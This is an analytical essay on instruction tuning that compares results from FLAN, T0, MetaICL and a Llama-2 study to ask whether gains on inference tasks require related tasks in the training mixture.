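# Do instruction-tuned language models generalise to new tasks only within the task clusters they were trained on?

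## What is instruction tuning, and what counts as a new task?

Instruction tuning trains a language model to carry out tasks that a user describes in words. It starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers train that model further on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction and paired with the desired answer. They hope the model will generalise from these tasks to kinds of request that never came up in training. Much of the research since 2021 examines how far models do this, and in particular whether a new task has to resemble a trained one for the tuning to help.

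A base model may continue the text of a request instead of carrying it out. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave LaMDA-PT, a Google base model, the sentence "The dog runs." and asked for a French translation. The model continued with "The dog runs after the cat", which is a sensible guess about what comes next on a web page but not a translation. It scored near zero on most text-writing tasks presented this way. LaMDA-PT has 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, or word pieces, of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues named the tuned version FLAN.

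### Turning a dataset into an instruction

The data for instruction tuning comes mostly from existing natural language processing datasets of questions with known answers. Wei and colleagues rewrote 62 of these datasets as instructions. One is CommitmentBank (CB), in which each item has a passage, a short statement and a label for how the two relate. In one item, the passage is a speaker talking about riding an exercise bike, ending with "I can't say that I really enjoy it", and the statement is "she really enjoys it".

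A template, meaning fixed wording with gaps, turns the item into a request. The passage comes first, then the question "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that", completed by the statement, and then the permitted answers: yes, no, or impossible to say. The desired answer here is "No".

Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of these reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review when the dataset is for classifying reviews. The full set of tasks, with their proportions, makes up the training mixture. Because CB has 250 training items and other datasets have tens of thousands, Wei and colleagues took at most 30,000 items from any dataset and limited the extra weight that a large one could get.

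For the training itself, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write out the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_j \log p_\theta(t_{ij} \mid s_i, t_{i,<j})$$

Here $s_i$ is the instruction together with its input, $t_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of the answer, $t_{i,<j}$ is the sequence of answer tokens before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the right token. The sum includes only answer tokens, so a low probability for "No" adds to the loss, but failing to predict the passage about the bike does not. Suppose "No" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the item adds 1.61 to the loss (with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.9, the item adds only 0.11.

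Under this formula, any behaviour that makes the right answer more likely, such as replying with one of three listed options, lowers the loss whether or not the model understands the instruction. The training is also short. Iyer and colleagues tuned their models on about 2 billion tokens, 0.6 per cent of Meta's training budget for the base model, OPT.

### Inference, generation and their scores

The bike item is an example of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some NLI datasets use only two answers, "follows" and "does not follow". Natural language generation (NLG) covers tasks whose answer is free text, such as translating "The dog runs." as "Le chien court.", summarising a news story, or describing a table in a sentence.

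Researchers test models on either kind of task in two main ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction and the new item, with no worked examples. In a test of in-context learning, the prompt also contains a few solved items, and the model has to work out from them what to do with the next one, without any change to its weights. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained models specifically for in-context learning. Each training sequence contained several solved items and one more from the same task, and the loss covered only the last answer. Their main experiments used no written instructions, so MetaICL is related to instruction tuning but not an example of it. Both raise the same problem of what counts as a new task.

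NLI is usually scored by accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. Accuracy has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing at random among the allowed answers, which is 33.3 per cent with three answers and 50 per cent with two. An accuracy of 45 per cent therefore shows some ability on CB, which has three answers, but none on RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), which has two. Where one answer is much more common than the others, a model that always gives that answer will score above chance without using the text. Min and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which scores each possible answer separately and averages the scores with equal weight.

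Because the model can write anything, evaluators also need a way to decide which answer it gave. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, compare the probabilities that their tuned model, T0, gives to the permitted answers and take the highest. Wei and colleagues list the options in the prompt instead. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, let the model write freely and use BERTScore, which measures closeness in meaning, so that a correct answer in unexpected words still counts. The same model can get different accuracies under these three procedures.

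Free text has no single right answer, so researchers compare the output with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. If the reference is "The restaurant serves cheap Italian food" and the output is "The restaurant serves inexpensive Italian food", five of the six words match, for a ROUGE-1 of 83, and three of the five pairs match, for a ROUGE-2 of 60. BLEU, the usual score for translation, measures what share of the output's runs of one to four words appear in the reference, and penalises output that is too short.

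All of these metrics measure word overlap. If the output had used "expensive" where the reference has "cheap", it would have got the same ROUGE scores as it did with "inexpensive", despite meaning the opposite. A BLEU of 30 can't be compared with an accuracy of 30 per cent, and generation has no chance level in the sense that NLI does.

### Task clusters and the ladder of distance

Whether a task counts as new depends on which tasks are considered the same kind. Researchers sort datasets into task clusters, nearly always by hand and by convention. Wei and colleagues sorted their 62 datasets into twelve clusters, including translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and NLI, which has seven datasets. Iyer and colleagues pooled 1,991 tasks from eight earlier collections into more than a hundred categories and merged some labels by judgement, such as "hate speech detection"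 with "toxic language detection". Sanh and colleagues call the sorting of language tasks "fuzzy" and say that they group tasks more by format than by the skill required. It is debatable whether clusters are a sound unit, but every experiment of this kind relies on some such grouping.

Given a list of tasks, we can describe how far each task is from the training mixture. Iyer and colleagues test at three distances, and Bigoulaeva and colleagues use a fourth for tasks that are not on the list. QNLI, a natural language inference dataset in which the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, can fall at three of these four distances, depending only on what else the model was trained on.

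| Rung | What the training mixture contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of a trained task | The target task, with other items | QNLI is in the mixture, and the test uses fresh QNLI items |
| In-cluster held-out task | Related tasks from the same cluster, without the target task | Another NLI dataset is in the mixture, and QNLI is not |
| Out-of-cluster task | Nothing from the target task's cluster | The mixture has no NLI dataset |
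| Out-of-distribution task | Irrelevant, since the target task fits no cluster on the list | QNLI cannot stand here; GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, can |

Bigoulaeva and colleagues built such mixtures for Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta. The first combined the target task with every cluster except NLI, the second replaced the target task with a related NLI task, and the third had only the non-NLI clusters. A fourth, even more distant mixture had only generation tasks.

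This design is useful because it keeps the target task fixed while the training changes. Comparing different tasks, such as QNLI, which is near the training mixture, and GSM8K, which is far from it, mixes up distance with difficulty. A model may do badly on arithmetic problems because no cluster covers them or because they are hard. Researchers often subtract the chance level from each score before averaging, but this does not remove the problem.

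Changing the training mixture can move a task between the upper three rungs of the ladder, but whether a task belongs on the bottom rung, out-of-distribution, depends on which list of clusters is used. For example, Bigoulaeva and colleagues follow the clusters of Wei and colleagues and class GSM8K as fitting none of them, yet the original FLAN list has a miscellaneous cluster that includes a dataset of mathematics questions. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" more broadly elsewhere in the same paper, applying it to a generation task whose cluster they had left out of training. On the ladder, that is an out-of-cluster task.

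Papers define "unseen task" differently, so two papers can both report results on unseen tasks but test different degrees of generalisation. In some earlier work, a task was unseen if the same dataset was absent from training, even if the training data included many similar datasets. Wei and colleagues adopted a stricter rule: a dataset counts as unseen only if the training mixture had nothing from any cluster to which the dataset belongs. This rule requires a separate tuned model for each cluster under test, trained on everything else.

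### A strong claim and a weak claim

The gain on a target task $T$ from tuning on a mixture $M$, written $G(T, M)$, is the model's score on $T$ after tuning minus the base model's score.

The strong claim is that tuning helps only on tasks from trained clusters, so $G(T, M)$ is zero or negative whenever $M$ contains no task from the cluster of $T$. On this view, a model tuned on translation, sentiment and summarisation would be no better at NLI than it was before tuning.

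The weak claim is that tuning helps more inside trained clusters than outside them. If $M_{\text{in}}$ includes tasks related to $T$ and $M_{\text{out}}$ doesn't, then $G(T, M_{\text{in}})$ is larger than $G(T, M_{\text{out}})$, at least on average. This claim allows for gains on all tasks, as long as the gains are smaller for tasks further from the trained clusters.

The strong claim is much easier to refute, because a single solid gain on a genuinely out-of-cluster task is enough. Testing the weak claim requires an average over many target tasks, and one exception barely weakens it. Evidence for the weak claim is not evidence for the strong one, because a score that falls from one rung to the next may still be well above the base model's score on both.

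The size of $G$ also depends on how one tests the base model. Given a plain instruction, LaMDA-PT may continue the text instead of doing the task, which makes almost any tuning look like a large improvement. Wei and colleagues avoided this by giving the base model prompts that it could complete as ordinary text. Bigoulaeva and colleagues go further and compare tuned models with base models that get solved examples in the prompt. A gain over the zero-shot base model can shrink or disappear against this stronger baseline, which makes it less clear that tuning has taught the model anything about the task.

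### Where inference ends

Whether the strong claim holds depends on what "outside the cluster" means, and research groups have defined it differently for NLI, the most popular test case.

Paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, is closely related to natural language inference. Two sentences mean the same thing when each follows from the other, so a paraphrase is inference in both directions. Wei and colleagues note this. They follow the literature in giving paraphrase detection its own cluster, but when they tested either cluster, they left both out of the training mixture.

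Sanh and colleagues chose differently which tasks to hold out. They held out all NLI datasets, reasoning that most people can judge whether one sentence follows from another without training for it, which makes NLI a fair test of generalisation. They also held out sentence completion, where the model picks the likelier ending to a story or sentence, because it might be too similar to NLI, but they kept paraphrase detection in training. When Wei and colleagues tested NLI, they removed paraphrase detection from training but kept their commonsense cluster, which includes sentence-completion datasets such as HellaSwag and StoryCloze.

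Min and colleagues were the most permissive. Their "non-NLI" training set keeps four paraphrase datasets (MRPC, QQP, PAWS and a set of paired medical questions) and five fact-checking datasets (FEVER, Climate-FEVER, TabFact, LIAR and one on health claims). In fact-checking, the model usually gets a claim and some evidence and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. This is the same task as NLI, though not every dataset here has that form (LIAR is about how true short political statements are). The training set also includes WikiQA, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and the test task QNLI requires much the same judgement. SICK appears in the published lists as both a training task and an NLI test task.

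So a gain on NLI in the MetaICL experiment could count against the strong claim under Min and colleagues' boundary but count for very little under Wei and colleagues', because the gain may have come from training on a related task. Wei and colleagues' boundary is stricter and makes for a better test, but it can also let related data into training. QNLI was built from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and SQuAD is listed under reading comprehension in FLAN. A training mixture with no NLI datasets can therefore still contain the questions and passages used to make QNLI.

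## Does a model get better at inference without training on any inference task?

FLAN was the first large test of the strong claim. For the NLI test, Wei and colleagues tuned a copy of LaMDA-PT on ten of the twelve clusters, leaving out NLI and paraphrase detection. In the Google Research blog post *Introducing FLAN*, the team explains that it left out whole clusters because training on one question-answering dataset might help with another, so leaving out only the test dataset could skew the results.

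Tuning took 30,000 updates, under 2 per cent of the number of pretraining steps. Wei and colleagues then scored the model on each dataset with up to ten templates and averaged the scores. The average estimates how well the model would do for a user with an ordinary wording that nobody had picked to suit it.

### FLAN's scores on inference

The main results cover five datasets: CB, RTE and the three rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose makers gathered hard items by looking for examples that a model got wrong. In one ANLI item, the passage describes a German singer who won a television game show and got bad reviews every week from the jury of another show. The question is whether it follows that people on television disliked him, and the right answer is yes.

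The table gives accuracy in per cent. GPT-3 is OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, and "examples" are solved items in the prompt.

| Dataset | Chance level | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, examples | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 47.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 43.9 |
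| ANLI round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 34.5 | 40.2 | 47.0 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 34.8 | 46.4 | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 58.9 | 70.4 | 78.3 |

FLAN beat its base model on all five datasets, by 9.2 points on average. Much of that average comes from CB, the least reliable of the five. CB's test set has only 56 items, and FLAN's score on it varied across templates with a standard deviation of 14.7 points. Without CB, the average gain is 6.2 points. The 4-point gain on ANLI round 2 would not be convincing alone, since a score on 1,000 items has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. The gains of about 8 points on rounds 1 and 3 are much less likely to be due to chance.

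Wei and colleagues emphasise that FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of 25 tasks. This is weak evidence about the strong claim, because the two models have different base models. FLAN's, LaMDA-PT, was already 14 points ahead of GPT-3 on RTE before any tuning. GPT-3's score on RTE also depends heavily on the prompt. When Sanh and colleagues tried ten wordings, one gave 58.8 per cent and the other nine gave about 53, close to chance.

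The comparison is fairer when LaMDA-PT gets solved examples. These hardly helped it on the five datasets, and FLAN without examples led by 6 to 29 points. Wei and colleagues report less favourable results for the other four NLI datasets in an appendix. FLAN without examples beat LaMDA-PT with examples on MNLI (51 against 44) and QNLI (59.6 against 55.7), but lost on WNLI (61.0 against 64.8) and, more clearly, on SNLI (43.0 against 54.7). FLAN reached 62.3 on SNLI when it also got examples, so it could do better on that dataset than its score from instructions alone suggests.

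### Tasks that already look like ordinary text

The same method barely helped on seven other out-of-cluster tasks that Wei and colleagues tested, which covered commonsense reasoning and coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun or name refers to). Most of these tasks involve finding the most likely way to complete a text, which a base model learns to do in pretraining.

| Task | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | Difference |
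|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | +12.7 |
| CoPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | +0.6 |
| PiQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | +0.6 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | −0.6 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | −1.0 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | −20.0 |

FLAN beat its base model on three of the seven tasks in this table, and only the gain on StoryCloze is large enough to matter. Google Research counted improvements on all but four of the 25 tasks in its blog post. The template averages in the final paper show five exceptions, four of them in this table.

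Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction is redundant when the task is already text completion. When Sanh and colleagues tested this on their model, T0, removing the instruction from HellaSwag raised accuracy from 33.7 to 57.9 per cent, but removing it from Winogrande made little difference. Redundancy also can't explain the 20-point drop on ReCoRD, since a redundant instruction should leave the score unchanged.

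ReCoRD shares a cluster with CosmosQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about a passage, so Wei and colleagues tested both with the same tuned model. On CosmosQA, that model scored 58.4, against 33.8 for LaMDA-PT with examples. Tuning therefore improved performance a lot on CosmosQA but made it much worse on ReCoRD, although both tasks were equally far from the training mixture as measured by clusters. How well the base model already handles the form of a task seems to matter at least as much as the task's cluster. The flat results in the table are poor evidence for the strong claim, because LaMDA-PT already handled the form of most of these tasks with little trouble.

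### Three ablations

Wei and colleagues ran three ablations relevant to NLI. An ablation is an experiment that removes or varies one component to see what it contributes.

In the first, they varied the number of training clusters from one to seven and held out NLI, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, where the model answers from memory without a passage. Scores on the held-out clusters rose as they added training clusters, though sentiment analysis contributed very little. This contradicts the strong claim, since none of the added clusters was under test. We can't tell from this which clusters matter for NLI, though, because each cluster joined a mixture that already held the earlier ones. Sentiment analysis might have contributed more if it had come first.

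A follow-up experiment kept the seven clusters but varied their contents. Increasing the number of datasets per cluster from one to four improved held-out scores by almost 10 per cent on average, but increasing the number of templates per dataset from one to ten had a negligible effect. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten templates so that the model would not depend on one wording.

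The second ablation varied model size. Tuning helped the largest models on held-out tasks but made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at them. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the training tasks uses up a small model's capacity. They used only one set of held-out clusters for this ablation and say that rotating the clusters would have been better.

The third ablation removed the instructions from training. One version of the model was trained on only inputs and answers. Another was trained with the task and dataset names in front of each input, such as a tag for translation into French before "The dog runs." The table gives BLEU for translation and accuracy for the other tasks.

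| Prompt in training | Prompt in test | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 |
| Input only | Instruction | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 |
| Dataset name | Instruction | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 |

Instructions clearly mattered for the other three clusters, but on NLI, the model that had dataset names instead of instructions in both training and testing did better than FLAN. Wei and colleagues trace this to CB, where that model scored 83.9. Without CB, the two models are level at about 54 per cent on the remaining four datasets, where LaMDA-PT scores 48. Even the model trained on bare inputs beat LaMDA-PT's five-dataset average of 47.0 by 3.5 points. So the NLI gain is real, but it doesn't clearly depend on learning to follow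 instructions. Learning the answer format is another possible explanation.

### A much smaller model that also gained

Sanh and colleagues found that a smaller model could also benefit, although the size ablation had suggested that only very large ones could. Their model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth of FLAN's. They started from a version of T5, an older Google model, and tuned it on 39 datasets in eight clusters. They left out four clusters at once (NLI, coreference, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation) and tested one model on all of them, rather than tuning a separate model for each.

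The table gives median accuracy over the test prompts for T0, a smaller T0, and a version trained with only one prompt per dataset.

| Dataset | Chance level | Untuned, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion, one prompt per dataset | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.7 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| ANLI round 2 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| ANLI round 3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
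| CB | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 79.2 | 81.2 |

The untuned model scored at or near chance on all five datasets, and tuning on tasks other than NLI raised its scores well above chance on each. It gained 29 points on RTE, far more than FLAN's 5.

Part of this difference comes from the baseline. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT prompts that it could complete as ordinary text, whereas Sanh and colleagues gave the untuned T5 the same instructions as T0. Untuned T5 also scored near chance on CoPA, where LaMDA-PT got 90 per cent. It is weak at completing text in general. On a standard test of predicting the final word of a passage, it was right 6.2 per cent of the time, against 72.5 per cent for a GPT-3 model of similar size. A score at chance may therefore mean that the model couldn't judge inference, or only that the prompt didn't elicit useful answers.

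The 3-billion-parameter T0 gained on two inference datasets, RTE and CB, but stayed at chance in all three rounds of a third, ANLI. Gu, Ke and colleagues (2022) found a similar split in *Learning Instructions with Unlabeled Data for Zero-Shot Cross-Task Generalization* when they tuned a 700-million-parameter T5 model on T0's training clusters, using just 100 items per dataset. Its score rose from 32.8 to 54.2 on CB and from 48.4 to 58.2 on RTE, but stayed at chance on ANLI round 1. When they used only a tenth of the datasets, its CB and RTE scores barely changed.

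The CB figures near 50 also need caution, because CB's three answers are not equally common. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, shows how much this can matter, since GPT-3 with examples had an accuracy of 75.6 on CB but an F1 score of only 52.0. The small models' gains on RTE are better evidence, because RTE has just two answers and the 3-billion-parameter T0 was 14 points above chance.

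Sanh and colleagues offer two reasons why these models gained when FLAN's small models lost. One is that their prompts were more varied. They collected them from 36 contributors and encouraged an open style. One prompt for paraphrase detection, for example, casts the user as a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two questions can be merged. Variety increased the gain but wasn't necessary for it, since the 11-billion-parameter model still rose by 27 points on RTE and by 5 to 7 on ANLI with a single prompt per dataset.

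Their other reason is more plausible. T5 learned in pretraining to fill in missing stretches of text, and it has an encoder, a separate component for reading the input, while LaMDA-PT only predicts what comes next. Earlier work had found that learning to fill gaps prepares a model better for later tuning. Neither group tested this by tuning both kinds of model on the same mixture.

Two other differences could have contributed. T0, unlike FLAN's NLI model, was trained on paraphrase data. Also, a model that starts at chance has almost no room to get worse, so the kind of damage Wei and colleagues saw would hardly show up in T0's NLI scores. The capacity explanation still looks doubtful as a general rule, since a 3-billion-parameter model learned T0's training tasks and improved on RTE anyway.

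### What leaving out a cluster proves

The strong claim, taken literally, fails for NLI, because two research groups using different base models and mixtures found gains without any NLI training. A defender of the claim could reply that the mixture may have kept a task that is effectively NLI under another name, or that the model may have learned inference in pretraining and tuning only brought out that ability.

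#### Near-equivalents in the training mixture

Of T0's training tasks, paraphrase detection seems the most likely to have taught it inference. Sanh and colleagues defend keeping it because one of them checked ANLI and RTE by hand and found almost no items where the statement both follows from the passage and paraphrases it. They also cite an earlier finding that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE gives worse results than training on RTE alone.

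The two tasks therefore have different right answers, but they may still share a skill. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 was weak at several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, including paraphrase, inference and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. If comparing texts is a separate skill, T0 could have learned it from three paraphrase datasets. T0's score on WiC, which was also held out, gives this idea only limited support, because it rose from 50.2 to 57.2, much less than its score on RTE did.

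FLAN's NLI model wasn't trained on paraphrase data, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But it was trained on reading comprehension, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The bike item from CB becomes a BoolQ item if we replace the statement "she really enjoys it" with the question "Does she really enjoy it?" The model was also trained on coreference tasks, and WNLI is made from the same kind of pronoun puzzle.

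Sanh and colleagues trained T0 on paraphrase tasks but not BoolQ, the reverse of FLAN's mixture, so neither can explain both models' gains. Each model may still have learned from a different task similar to NLI. Two versions of T0 trained on more datasets don't settle the matter. Adding ten datasets, nine of them for question answering, cut the median on RTE from 81.2 to 65.0. Adding another six, including BoolQ and WiC, raised it to 84.8. The recovery fits the idea that BoolQ teaches inference, but T0 had already scored 81.2 without it. A cleaner test would remove every task in which the model judges one text against another, but neither group ran one.

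#### What pretraining had already supplied

Memorising test items during pretraining is unlikely to explain the improvement on inference tasks. Wei and colleagues found that nearly all items in ANLI rounds 1 and 2 overlapped with LaMDA-PT's pretraining text, but over 97 per cent of the overlaps were in the passages, which come from Wikipedia, rather than the statements. Pretraining on a passage doesn't supply the answer for a newly written statement about it. On RTE, FLAN scored 84.2 on the items with no overlap and 84.1 on the full set. Sanh and colleagues found matches for just 6 of 1,000 ANLI statements and about 5 per cent of RTE statements, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France".

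Pretraining may also have taught the skill, and that is much harder to rule out. Sanh and colleagues point out that the web is full of trivia questions with their answers, which amount to training data for question answering. Reading exercises marked "true", "false" or "not given" would do the same for NLI. LaMDA-PT scored 73.3 per cent on RTE before any tuning, so it had already learned something about inference.

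The GPT-3 results suggest that the ability to judge inference was still rare in base models at the time. Every version smaller than the full 175-billion-parameter model was at chance on ANLI, even with solved examples, and only the full model was convincingly above chance on RTE. This makes it less likely that an 11-billion-parameter T5 already had the ability in a usable form, but a model may have an ability that solved examples don't bring out.

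Another experiment by Wei and colleagues gives more direct evidence of hidden ability. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and learns only a short sequence of numerical inputs to put in front of each item. With ten such inputs, learned from the full training set of each task, the untuned LaMDA-PT reached 82.0 per cent on RTE and 87.5 on CB, both higher than FLAN's averages from instructions alone. The comparison isn't perfect, because the learned inputs contain some information about the task. But ten inputs can hardly hold a method for judging inference, so most of what LaMDA-PT needed must already have been in its weights.

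I find it most plausible, then, that tuning on other tasks made an existing ability easier to use.

It would explain why such brief tuning had such an effect, and why tuning helped so little on tasks that LaMDA-PT could already complete as plain text. On this reading, the strong claim is wrong about scores, but whether a model can learn a new kind of task from unrelated ones remains open.

Neither experiment tests the weak claim, because neither group tuned a comparison model on the same mixture plus some related NLI datasets. We therefore can't tell from the results how much higher the scores on RTE or ANLI would have been with a related task in training.

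## How much does a related task in training add?

To measure how much a related task adds, researchers can compare two models on the same target task, where one model was trained on the related task and the other was not, and their training is otherwise as similar as possible. Bigoulaeva and colleagues made this comparison for NLI, using the four mixtures described earlier. Min and colleagues made a similar comparison for question answering and classification, with a much smaller model and no written instructions.

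### Four mixtures, two inference tasks

Bigoulaeva and colleagues rebuilt FLAN's training data on a smaller scale. They took 37 of the 62 datasets, kept Wei and colleagues' clusters and templates, and sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, which gave 63,556 examples. They trained their main models for one pass over a random 20,000 of these, which took about eight hours per model on a single graphics processor. The models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. They trained Llama-2 13B three times with different random seeds, and the other two models once each in the experiments on training mixtures.

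Scoring free answers with BERTScore makes the chance level an unreliable floor. Untuned Llama-2 13B scored 34.2 on CoPA, which has two options and therefore a chance level of 50, so a score a few points from chance means little under this procedure.

The first comparison was between groups of tasks within the main models. Llama-2 13B scored an average of about 33 points above chance on four tasks from the training mixture and about 19 on three related tasks. But the second average combines 32 points on StoryCloze with 12 on QNLI and 13 on a pronoun task. It therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the group, and the comparison can't show whether the model scored lower on the related tasks because they were further from the training mixture or because they were harder.

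The four mixtures avoid this by keeping the targets fixed. One target is MNLI, an NLI dataset with three possible answers and two test sets. The "matched" set has the same kinds of text as MNLI's training data, and the "mismatched" set has other kinds. The other target is QNLI, in which the model has to decide whether a sentence answers a question. In one item of this type, the question is "How did Luther express the destruction?" and the sentence, which describes Martin Luther's sympathy for the peasants' grievances, does not answer it. Each target serves as the related task for the other.

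The table gives the scores of Llama-2 13B, averaged over three runs.

| Training mixture | MNLI matched (chance 33.3) | MNLI mismatched (chance 33.3) | QNLI (chance 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation tasks only | 37.6 | 37.1 | 54.3 |
| Every cluster except NLI | 51.2 | 53.1 | 66.3 |
| Every cluster except NLI, plus the related task | 56.5 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| Every cluster except NLI, plus the target task | 64.8 | 65.0 | 74.4 |

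The score on matched MNLI is 13.6 points higher when the training mixture includes every cluster except NLI than when it includes only generation tasks. Adding QNLI raises the score by another 5.3 points, and replacing QNLI with MNLI itself raises it by another 8.3. The corresponding gains on QNLI are 12.0, 1.7 and 6.4 points.

Tasks outside the NLI cluster produce the largest gain on both targets, accounting for half of the total rise on matched MNLI and 60 per cent on QNLI. The related task adds the least, a fifth of the rise on MNLI and less than a tenth on QNLI.

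With no examples in the prompt, the base model scored 32.1 on matched MNLI and 51.5 on QNLI. Tuning without any NLI task raised these scores by 19.1 and 14.8 points respectively, which is $G(T, M_{\text{out}})$. With a related task in the mixture, the gain $G(T, M_{\text{in}})$ was 24.4 points on MNLI and 16.5 on QNLI. The averages agree with the weak claim, since the gain is larger inside the cluster. But the model trained without NLI tasks still got 78 per cent of the in-cluster gain on MNLI and 90 per cent on QNLI, far from what the strong claim implies.

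### How solid is the related-task step?

The gains behind these averages vary a lot between runs. Adding QNLI to the training data raised Llama-2 13B's score on matched MNLI by 12.0 points in one run but by only 2.0 and 1.8 in the other two. Adding MNLI changed the QNLI score by +0.1, −2.7 and +7.6 points. Most of the average gain on each target therefore comes from a single run, and a different run for each.

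With three runs, the standard error of the related-task step is about 3 points on either target, so a gain of 5.3 could easily be chance and a gain of 1.7 is indistinguishable from zero. The step from generation tasks to every cluster except NLI is much better supported, with gains of 9.6 to 18.1 points across runs on MNLI and 10.9 to 13.3 on QNLI. The step from the related task to the target was also positive in all six cases, though it ranged from 3.9 to 11.1 points.

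Bigoulaeva and colleagues say that closeness to the training tasks has a consistent effect, but that the trend isn't statistically significant because there are so few target tasks. This is a fair account of the overall trend, but the effect of having a related task in training is not consistent. It helps in some cases and hurts in others, by varying amounts.

The table gives the change in score from adding the related task to a training mixture of every cluster except NLI. It includes the smaller models and a second version of each model, tuned to write two solved examples of the task before answering.

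| Model | What it learns to write | Matched MNLI, after adding QNLI | QNLI, after adding MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B, three runs | Answer only | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, one run | Answer only | +5.0 | −0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, one run | Answer only | +5.3 | −7.5 |
| Llama-2 13B, three runs | Examples, then answer | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, one run | Examples, then answer | −1.6 | −3.7 |
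| Mistral 7B, one run | Examples, then answer | +1.3 | −7.0 |

Adding QNLI to training raised MNLI scores in five of the six rows, by 1 to 5 points, while adding MNLI raised QNLI scores in only one. The rows aren't independent, since they share base models and training data, but the pattern looks more like an effect that depends on which task is added than a general benefit of training on a related task.

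Each single run deserves little weight, because differences of a few points are probably noise. In Llama-2 7B, adding QNLI took matched MNLI to 49.7, slightly higher than the 48.8 from adding MNLI itself. Training on a related task is unlikely to help more with MNLI than training on MNLI does.

The answer-only version of Mistral often wrote extra text, or listed every option with a tick or cross emoji, so the scoring procedure couldn't identify its answer. After training on a mixture that included SNLI, it scored 25.4 on SNLI, well below chance. The version that wrote examples before answering scored 88.8, so Mistral could evidently learn the task. Because of these formats, Bigoulaeva and colleagues left the answer-only Mistral results out of their analysis of task distance. Formatting may not explain the drop on QNLI, however, since the example-writing version's score fell by almost as much.

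### What else differed between the mixtures

The step from "every cluster except NLI" to "plus the related task" may have removed training examples as well as added them. If the total stayed at 20,000 examples, as in the main models, every NLI example replaced one from another cluster. Those other clusters contributed a lot, so losing some of their examples could offset part of what the related task added.

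Which tasks count as NLI matters here too. Bigoulaeva and colleagues describe their mixture as all generation tasks and all language-understanding tasks "except for those in the NLI cluster". By that description, they kept any paraphrase data among their 37 datasets, whereas FLAN excluded paraphrase data from training for its NLI test. They also list BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, among their training tasks.

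If the model had already learned to compare two texts from paraphrase and BoolQ items, it would gain less from an official NLI dataset, and the related-task step would be too small. Some of the 13.6-point step on MNLI would then come from related tasks that conventional clusters put elsewhere. Training on a fifth mixture without the paraphrase and BoolQ datasets would show how much. The 13.6-point step also introduced tasks in which the model picks from listed answers, which it doesn't learn to do from generation tasks, so not all of the gain can count as transfer of skill.

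MNLI and QNLI may also not be closely related, even though they share a cluster. MNLI pairs a text with a statement and has three possible answers, whereas QNLI uses a question and has two. SNLI is much closer to MNLI, with the same format and the same three answers. As a rough check, the main models, whose training mixture included both MNLI and SNLI, averaged 73.9 on matched MNLI, compared with 64.8 for the models that had MNLI as their only NLI task. The difference was at least 7 points in every run.

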